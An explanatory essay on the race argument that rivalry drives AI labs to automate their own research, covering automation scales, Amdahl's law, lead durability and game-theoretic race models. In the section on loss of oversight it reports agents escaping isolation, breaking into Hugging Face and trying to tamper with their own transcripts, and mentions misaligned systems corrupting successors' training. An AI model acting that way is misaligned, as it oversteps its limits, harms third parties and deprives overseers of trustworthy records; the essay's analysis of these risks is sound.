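# How competition pushes AI developers to automate their own research

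## The argument that rivalry forces labs to automate research

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known; xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. The leading labs now use their own models for a growing share of the work of building new ones. The race argument is the claim that rivalry would make labs automate this work as fast as they can, even if each of them thought the result undesirable.

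The labs are open about wanting to automate AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that one was a few years away. It is harder to establish that rivalry is the motive, because a company with no competitors would still have reasons to automate its most expensive work.

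### What AI research consists of

Chan and colleagues divide the cycle of AI research and development (R&D) into four stages. Researchers think of ideas and choose among them, design experiments (mostly by writing code and assembling data), run the experiments on large clusters of chips, and analyse the results, which suggest the next ideas. The biggest job in the cycle is the training run, in which a model learns from data, sometimes for three months or more. Evaluations then test what the model can do and how it behaves. Throughout the cycle, people decide which problems deserve effort, who gets computing power and whether a model is fit for use.

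Automation takes a different form at each stage of research. A model can propose or rank hypotheses. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human experts. An agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) can write, run and repair code. An AI monitor can watch a training run for signs of failure, though there is little evidence on how well this works. Labs already use language models on a massive scale to grade other models' output, which once took human judgement, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

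Deciding what to research is the last part of the work to be automated. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) judged engineering tasks easier to automate than generating ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) still reported large gaps in choosing goals, but rated the company's model Claude as equal or superior to skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

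To track this, the research organisation Epoch AI divided a lab's work into more than sixty tasks and proposed a six-level scale for each. The definitions below paraphrase its _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026). O*NET is the US database of occupations and their tasks.

| Level | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself does not change |
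| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

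The ratings are rough, and Epoch AI calls its own first set quite subjective, but Anthropic has adopted the scale. In September 2026, it rated about a quarter of its AI research at level 4 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*) and none at level 5 (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*), the first level without human supervision.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

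Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better models, which then build still better ones. It is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic uses the term only for the full form, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, and says it has not reached that stage.

Automating AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion, an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The phrase comes from the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that once people built a machine smarter than themselves, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind." Today's version of the idea usually starts with software. Better models act as a larger and faster research workforce that finds better algorithms and data. The lab can put the improved models back to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

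Experts disagree about whether the loop would keep accelerating. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that some participants expected rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability, while others expected a plateau. Each side could explain away the evidence that favoured the other. For example, when current models fail at a task, one observer sees a lasting bottleneck, while another expects models to manage it within a year.

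### The premises

The race argument does not need an explosion. It needs automation to confer an advantage that no lab can afford to leave to the others. Toner and colleagues put the conclusion in one sentence: competition is likely to push developers to automate their own work "as rapidly as they can", even if they dislike the effects. They do not spell out the steps, which are these:

1. Automating research speeds it up.
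2. The speed of research decides which lab leads.
3. Leading is worth a great deal.
4. Rivals will automate whatever any one lab does.
5. The dangers of automated research fall on everyone, while the cost of holding back falls on the lab that holds back.

Therefore each lab automates as fast as it can, even if all would prefer that none did.

The argument needs only a weak form of its first premise, that lab leaders expect automation to speed up research. The size of the speed-up is in dispute, but leaders will act on what they expect, and that is enough to start a race even if the gains later disappoint.

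*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lab's lead could grow through internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. A lab that automates its research with its best internal model gets a better model sooner, which automates more research, so the labs furthest ahead are best placed to extend their lead. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic. It would be much weaker if progress depended mainly on something other than research labour. Computing power is the obvious candidate. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, a lab with more chips could beat a lab with more automated researchers.

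Revenue figures give the third premise some support. *An update on AI's most important number* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. But Anthropic began far behind OpenAI in 2024 and had nearly caught up by 2026, and both grew enormously over that period. The figures therefore show how much it is worth to be at the frontier, but they are much weaker evidence that being first there is worth more than being a close second, which the race argument depends on.

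The last two premises can be written as inequalities. Let V be what a lab gives up by holding back alone, D the harm that a disaster would do to the lab and its people, and q the amount by which holding back alone lowers the chance of disaster. The lab keeps going when V is greater than q × D. If all the labs hold back together, the chance of disaster falls by a larger amount, Q, and each lab gives up less, v, because nobody overtakes it. Every lab prefers joint restraint when Q × D is greater than v. The race argument describes the case in which both inequalities hold.

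Written this way, the argument works only if q is close to zero. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone ought to put D very high, and then even a small q could be enough to outweigh V. Premise 4 is meant to keep q low, since one lab's absence changes little if the others carry on regardless. This reasoning would fail if a lab's restraint eased the pressure on its rivals, or if much of the danger came from accidents with the lab's own systems, which it can prevent by itself.

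Some developers go further and suggest that q may be negative. Anthropic would welcome an effective slowdown in general, but warns that one that let the least cautious actors catch up could make everyone less safe. It says a pause by a single lab would change which lab leads and accomplish little else. On that view, a careful lab should keep going even if leading earned it nothing, to prevent a less careful one from taking the lead. This argument is separate from the commercial one, and it is convenient for any company that considers itself careful.

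The premises also don't establish that a lab will automate its research "as fast as it can", only that it will go faster than it would like. The stronger conclusion requires that every delay, however small, lose the lab more than it saves. Another week of testing may barely reduce a lab's lead and still catch a serious fault.

Good's sentence is about machines and does not mention companies. By April 2025 Stix and colleagues had tied automated research to competition between companies, and in January 2026 Toner and colleagues stated the race argument explicitly. Chan, Winter and colleagues followed in September 2026 with *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field. They write that automating AI research "would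 offer a major competitive edge", and they want governments to prepare tools for verifying agreements to slow down, given the pressure to race ahead. They cite the competitive edge as a reason to expect AI research to be automated before most other work, but they do not claim that the labs would stop automating it if the edge vanished.

### What the labs might regret

Chan and colleagues also give the fullest account of what "undesirable" would mean here. They have three concerns.

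The first risk is that AI capabilities would advance faster than society can steer them or adapt to them. Cyberattacks, biological attacks and disruption of the labour market would all come sooner, but the defences against them might not. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each patient.

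The second is loss of oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to spot problems and lose the expertise to do so. Chan and colleagues, in the paper on measurement, define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation widens the gap if it produces more code and experiments than people can check. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that no human employee would accept. In the extreme case, a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, could corrupt the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues point to a case from July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated over a makeshift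 message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

The third concern is power. States, companies and branches of government can check each other only while none can vastly out-think the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first or threaten to.

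The third danger, the erosion of checks, fits the race argument badly. Premise 5 is that the dangers fall on everyone, but the party that wins an intelligence explosion would hold the unchecked power and might not count that as a harm. The claim that all would prefer that none automated is therefore strongest for loss of control, which would harm everyone, and weakest for the erosion of checks.

None of this is certain, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. AI might surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society time. The same automation could also speed up safety research and bring medical cures forward by years or decades.

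### Other reasons to automate

A lab with no rivals might automate its research just as eagerly. Stix and colleagues call AI researchers the "scarcest and highest-value labor" in these companies, so even a monopolist would profit from needing fewer of them. AI research also suits automation because it is done on computers and has many clear measures of success, and the labs know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Toner and colleagues describe a natural spillover in which people who build models all day try them first on their own tasks.

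A second reason to automate research is the belief that the result will be good. Anthropic expects that AI capable of building itself could bring enormous benefits in science and health care, along with a greater risk of losing control. Someone who expects the benefits to outweigh that risk does not see the result as a bad outcome that rivalry is needed to explain.

The third is safety. Labs hope that automated researchers will find ways to keep AI systems under control, and some early results are encouraging. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23 percent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours,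 using computing that cost about $18,000. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A more general worry is that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure.

These motives mix with rivalry. A lab may want automated safety research precisely because its competitors are moving too fast for the human kind.

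### Telling the reasons apart

The four explanations differ in some of their predictions, but they all predict that labs will automate more and more, so a rising share of automated work isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

If rivalry sets the pace of automation, a lab should automate faster when a competitor catches up and slow down when it has a comfortable lead. A lab that automates only to save money should respond to the price of researchers and computing power, whatever its competitors do. A company without rivals would also keep any human review whose benefits to it outweighed the drawbacks, so a lab that drops reviews it considers worthwhile, and says it has no time for them, is behaving as the race argument predicts.

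An offer of joint restraint would be a better test of whether rivalry drives a lab to automate its research. A lab driven by rivalry should accept a slowdown that binds everyone, while a lab that wants the profit or believes in the result should refuse. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The race argument predicts this answer, but giving it commits the company to little, because the systems for verifying such a pause do not exist and nobody can yet hold the company to it.

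Anthropic's use of computing power offers some evidence of the safety motive. According to Mint, in one week of July 2026 the company used about 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety work. In the part of that research driven by AI itself, safety's share was about 12 percent, and the other 88 percent went to other work. These are one company's own figures for a single week, and safety research also needs resources other than computing power.

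A company that mainly wants revenue has reason to sell its best model early. If it instead reserves the model for its own researchers, it probably values a lead over its rivals more than the sales. Toner and colleagues list the gap between internal and public models among the indicators worth tracking. A delayed release proves little by itself, since a lab may also hold a model back because it is dangerous. One would need to know whether the lab's own researchers were using the model in the meantime.

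Insiders' statements about their motives deserve some skepticism. Executives can take comfort in believing that their rivals leave them no choice, and the claim shifts the blame. Such statements are stronger evidence when they go against the speaker's interests or when the lab's conduct supports them. But much of the evidence about conduct is internal, and outsiders see little of it beyond what the companies choose to release.

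## What automation is worth to a lab in a race

The competitive pressure on a lab to automate depends on how much automation would speed up its research and how long the resulting lead would last. A lab may speed up enormously, but its rival may do the same a few months later.

### Why the last human steps matter most

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do part of the work ten times faster than people can. The project then takes as long as the remaining human work plus a tenth of the time that the automated part used to take. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer, and the formula bears his name. Amdahl's law is:

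speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how much faster that share now runs. With s = 10, the results are:

| Share automated (p) | Length of a 100-day project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 days | 1.8 |
| 80% | 28 days | 3.6 |
| 90% | 19 days | 5.3 |
| 100% | 10 days | 10 |

Raising the automated share of the work from 80 to 90 percent shortens a project from 28 days to 19, which increases a lab's yearly output by about half. Going from 90 to 100 percent also saves nine days, but it shortens the project from 19 days to 10 and nearly doubles yearly output. A lab in a race cares about how much research it finishes in a year, so each additional tenth of the work it automates is worth more than the one before.

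Better AI makes the difference larger. If s rises to 100, a lab that leaves a tenth of the work to people runs about 9 times faster than it did at the start, while a lab that automates everything runs 100 times faster. The first lab can never run more than 10 times faster, however good the AI gets.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to the labs in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They use "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research from people to AI agents, and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They think the labs have nearly finished handing over the work itself, and people already review less than 0.01 percent of what the agents do. People still set the broad direction of research and approve steps that are hard to reverse, such as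 starting a costly training run or releasing a model.

Those decisions become the bottleneck once everything else is fast. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step towards full automation brings a bigger speed-up than the one before, so a lab loses more and more by holding back. They think it loses most when labs compete and an early lead could become permanent, and they expect automation to continue until no human is left in the loop.

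According to Anthropic, its Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. If waiting were the only thing slowing a session, removing it would make the session five times faster. But a researcher can keep several sessions open and move between them, and then an idle session delays very little. The figure shows that people are slower than the agents, but not how much this delays research.

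Amdahl's law also counts human work only as delay, though human judgement can save time. A day of review that prevents one wasted three-month training run saves about as much time as ninety such reviews take. The work people still do is probably the work AI does worst, so automating it may bring much less than a tenfold gain. A lab that cared only about winning would keep every human step that saved it more time than it took. The steps most at risk are those that mainly protect other people or prevent disasters too rare to show up in the lab's own results, such as checking whether a model has hidden goals, which does both.

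### Whether an early lead lasts

The idea that a lead could become permanent comes partly from the labs. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation, in the essay *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. Judging by its title, the essay seems to be about competition between countries, so the quotation is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects from its competition with OpenAI.

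To see how automation affects a lead, suppose two labs are three months apart. The leader automates its research, which then runs four times faster, and the follower does the same three months later. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, starting from when the leader automated.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Lead in old-pace progress | Lead on the calendar |
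|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 9 | 36 | 24 | 12 months | 3 months |

By the time the follower automates, the leader is ahead by as much progress as used to take a year. That lead is worth a lot because customers can choose between the leader's model and one that would once have counted as a year out of date. But the follower still reaches every milestone three months after the leader, and the lead stops growing as soon as both have automated.

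If each lab's speed kept doubling every three months after it automated, the follower would stay three months behind, but the lead would grow to 24 months of progress at the old pace and then to 48. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that small differences in technical skill between firms could turn into large differences in capability and power. In this example, a three-month delay does produce a large difference in capability. But the lead becomes permanent only if something makes the follower progress more slowly than the leader did at the same stage.

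Money could widen the leader's lead. In one of the models by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI earns a firm more revenue, which it spends on more chips and data to improve the AI further. They consider it obvious that this loop already operates inside AI companies. Suppose that extra chips let the leader in the example run at five times the old pace from month three onwards, while the follower manages only four. A year later, the leader would be ahead by 24 months of progress at the old pace, which the follower would need six months to cover, and the lead would still be growing by both measures. When chips are scarce, the leader's purchases may also leave fewer for the follower. But outside investment pays for most of what the labs spend, so a follower whose investors believe in it can keep buying chips without matching the leader's sales.

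Secrecy would also help a leader by keeping its methods and best models from rivals. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, reported that researchers then doubted that labs were hiding much stronger models. A company's valuation depended on investors believing that it had a technical edge, so it had to show its best work. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, told Transformer that this might change once AI systems did most of the research. By 2026 Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wrote that labs appeared to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them, which is a long time compared with a three-month lead. But a model kept inside the company earns nothing from customers, so a leader that relies on secrecy gives up some of the revenue it would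 need to outspend its rivals.

A leader might also stop its rivals directly, by sabotaging their computers or persuading a government to restrict them. Fist and Khan worry that one company could gain a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. They cite the Dutch East India Company as a precedent for extreme corporate power. It won a world monopoly on nutmeg in the seventeenth century by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. They call the concern speculative for AI, but it is the only case where three calendar months could be enough, because the leader needs its advantage only until it has stopped the follower.

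Other forces would shrink a lead. A follower can study a rival's product, train its own model on the product's answers, read published research, hire the people who did the work, or steal the model. Even knowing that an approach works saves a lab from trying the ones that don't. If such leaks halved the work needed to repeat anything the leader had already done, the follower in the example would repeat that work at eight times the old pace while the leader advanced at four times. If the leaks were immediate, the follower would catch up three months after automating.

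Labs compete for researchers, and Meta reportedly offered some of them signing bonuses of $100 million. If automation let a lab employ fewer researchers, fewer people could leave with its ideas. But automation would also make theft more rewarding, because a stolen model could do as much research for the thief as the thief had chips to run.

### What could make the prize small

Removing people from the work gains a lab less when something else is also slow. If the 100-day project described earlier includes 20 days of computing that no researcher can speed up, 10 days of human decisions, and 70 days of work that AI does ten times faster, it now takes 37 days. Automating the decisions with the same speedup cuts that to 28 days, which raises output by about a third, whereas the same step nearly doubled output when there was no wait for computing.

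Labs depend heavily on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. They cite another that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. They also show that if a firm spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget indicates how much a small increase in that input adds to research effort. If labour's share is a third, 10 percent more labour adds about 3 percent to research effort. If the share stayed at a third as the lab added labour, ten times the labour would only about double the effort.

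Extra labour would produce more progress if AI researchers could learn more from fewer or smaller experiments. But Chan and colleagues report that if every experiment has to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody has yet established which case holds. Davidson, whose estimates of a possible explosion are among the more dramatic, told Transformer that limited computing power was "the strongest objection" to one. Pistillo and colleagues, who emphasise human bottlenecks, also cite the AI researcher Noam Brown's view that a lab with all the world's most brilliant people and a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than labs make today.

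Long training runs limit a leader in a similar way. If a run takes three months, a lab with a three-month lead can finish only one before its rival automates too. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. A lab can keep improving a model after its main training, or find methods that reach the same ability with less training. They do not know how far either can go.

Automation also has diminishing returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The model starts from the common observation that AI agents contribute to research but find only the easiest improvements, and it shows how this could produce a spurt of progress that then fades. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can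 never more than double, however little computing that process ends up needing.

A spurt of this kind would undo the leader's gain. Suppose that automated research in the two-lab example runs out of easy improvements after 12 months' worth of old-pace progress, and then returns to the old pace. The leader reaches that point in month three and the follower in month six. By then the leader is ahead by only three months of old-pace progress, the same lead it started with. It would have had a better model for a while, and perhaps gained customers as a result.

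The gains from automation might also be mostly in narrow abilities, such as optimising code against a clear measure, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. A lab could improve quickly in the narrow abilities and have little more to sell, so it would gain little extra revenue to spend on chips.

### How much automation speeds up research so far

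Cunningham and colleagues have tried to work out whether automation is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

- how much better algorithms get when research effort rises;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

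They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second must then exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

The best available estimate is that each point raises productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded; at 15 percent a point, the gain would have been roughly ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think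 even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

This weakens the claim that a lead reinforces itself, but a lab can benefit from automation without self-sustaining acceleration. At 9 percent, each point a lab gains on the index eventually leads to a little over half a point more, followed by smaller and smaller gains that bring the total to more than two points. A lab that refused to use AI in its research would miss these further gains.

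The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research effort at 1, but Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9. Those values would lower the threshold to between 8 and 13 percent, and 9 percent might already be enough. The threshold could also be higher, because the return is lower if research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

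Anthropic's own assessment in July 2026 was consistent with the 9 percent estimate. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. If that was right, a lab that removed its researchers that summer would have lost more from their absence than it gained in speed, and the pressure to automate the last human steps still came mostly from expectations about future models.

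Such assessments can be weak, though. METR (2026) found that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion was small and coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

Code output is also not enough to establish how much automation speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, whose colleagues do not all agree with him, has examined what this implies for the speed of research. If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, engineers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output, because the other work would then take up all their time.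 An eightfold rise therefore means either that other work limits research less than this assumes, or that much of the new code adds little.

Evidence on whether AI models were improving faster was mixed in the summer of 2026. Fist and Khan interpreted Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 as a sign that the company's recent models were improving at a new, faster rate, but Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August.

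The latest evidence suggests a larger effect. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems were probably contributing. That month, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share offering that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. METR did not attribute the whole doubling to automation, and its assessment covers only one company and one kind of task. Pistillo and colleagues also note that most of the decisive evidence was redacted.

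Even a doubling would matter in a close race. In the two-lab example, when the follower automated, the leader would be ahead by six months of progress at the old pace instead of three. Formal race models describe how the danger a lab would accept for a gain of that size depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

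## What formal models of races show

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest model of the race, two labs each choose whether to hold back or automate their research, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented numbers that stand for everything a lab cares about, from revenue to the chance of a disaster. Each lab gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both automate. A lab that holds back while its rival automates gets 0. The payoff for automating alone determines which of two well-known games the labs are playing.

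| What the labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both automate | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one automates | 4 for that lab, 0 for the other | 2 for that lab, 0 for the other |

The race argument is strongest when labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a lab gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back too. If its rival automates, it gets 1 by automating and 0 by holding back. Automating is better in both cases, so both labs automate and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither automated.

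The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. In this game, a lab does best by copying its rival. Both labs holding back and both automating are stable outcomes, because a lab that switched alone would see its payoff drop from 3 to 2 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 3p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), which equals 1 + p, for automating. Holding back is therefore better when the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back.

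The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab would do better by breaking its promise even if it fully trusted its rival, so an agreement needs enforcement. A penalty for automating of more than 1 would be enough, because a lab would then get less by automating than by holding back, which gives it 3 if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival automates. In the stag hunt, a lab that is confident its rival will hold back wants to do the same, so the labs need only assurance of each other's restraint. A promise may not provide that assurance, because even a lab that secretly means to automate has a reason to promise restraint. It gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival automates.

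Assurance also gets harder with more labs. In a stag hunt among five labs where a single defector spoils the outcome for the rest, each lab has to believe that all four others will hold back. If each of the four is 80 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 41 percent.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in the two-lab game. High trust is a high p. Shared upside is a large payoff when both labs hold back, and shared downside is a small payoff when both automate. Low exposure means a lab loses little by holding back alone, and low advantage means it gains little by automating alone. These conditions can partly replace one another. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5 lowers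 the trust a lab needs from 50 percent to 33 percent. Lowering the payoff for automating alone from 4 to 2 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Askell and her co-authors therefore dispute the assumption that the labs' payoffs are fixed. They think people sometimes see more conflict than there is, for example because they count gains relative to a rival instead of gains for themselves, and they want to correct such mistakes. That would help a lab that is wrong about its interests, but if a lab really would get 4 by automating alone, someone would have to change its incentives.

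It is hard to tell which game labs are in from what they say. Anthropic, for example, has promised to slow down if its rivals verifiably do. A lab in a stag hunt would make that promise, but so would a lab in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would also want its rivals to slow down.

### How much safety a team gives up

Labs do not simply choose between automating and holding back. They also choose how carefully to do it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built what became the standard model of that choice while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It works as follows:

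1. Several teams (n of them) race to build the first powerful AI.
2. Each team has a capability, x, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
3. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
4. A team's score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
5. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
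6. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 in a disaster.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, differences in skill will usually outweigh that, but if μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any fully careful one.

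Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, so it counts with a weight of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

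s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1), up to the same maximum. Weak teams take the largest risks because they are unlikely to win and so seldom bear the consequences.

If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the difference between their capabilities. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must drop to a safety level of s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of at most Δ/e, which means a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

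The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, and neither does giving skill a larger role. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, with enmity e = 0.5 and the importance of skill μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

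The most surprising result is that the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a team that may well be leading has a lot to lose from its own carelessness. Once teams learn their own capability, the weaker ones cut their precautions and the others have to respond. Also learning each other's capabilities can make the race more or less dangerous, depending on the enmity between teams and on how much capability matters (μ). If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner is likely only when all the teams are weak, whereas if capabilities are public, a close contest at the top is enough, even between two very capable teams. As μ grows, close contests remain much more common than races in which every team is weak.

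Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs in 2026 can compare their models on dozens of benchmarks within days of a release. If the race model is right, the field has permanently left the conditions under which a race is safest.

The model also applies to the argument that a careful lab should race to keep a careless one from winning. Even a lab with no enmity (e = 0) would rather win than see a less careful rival win, and it might give up some safety to improve its chances. But it would never go below the rival's safety level, because it would then be the more dangerous winner. If every lab had e = 0, all would choose complete safety. So a lab that cuts its precautions to match its least careful rival's must want something from winning besides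 a safe outcome.

### Luck, secrecy and desperate followers

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to the model. Their races are between two states, but the mathematics is the same for companies. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

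e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where the e outside the scores is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If a state is ahead by 0.1, which it could achieve by giving up a tenth of full safety, it wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10 and 99 percent when m is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information makes a race safer. In the model's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, publishing everyone's capabilities makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. Publication leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart and harder if they learn they are close. In a less decisive race, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the reduced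 competition between states that are far apart outweighs the increased competition between close ones.

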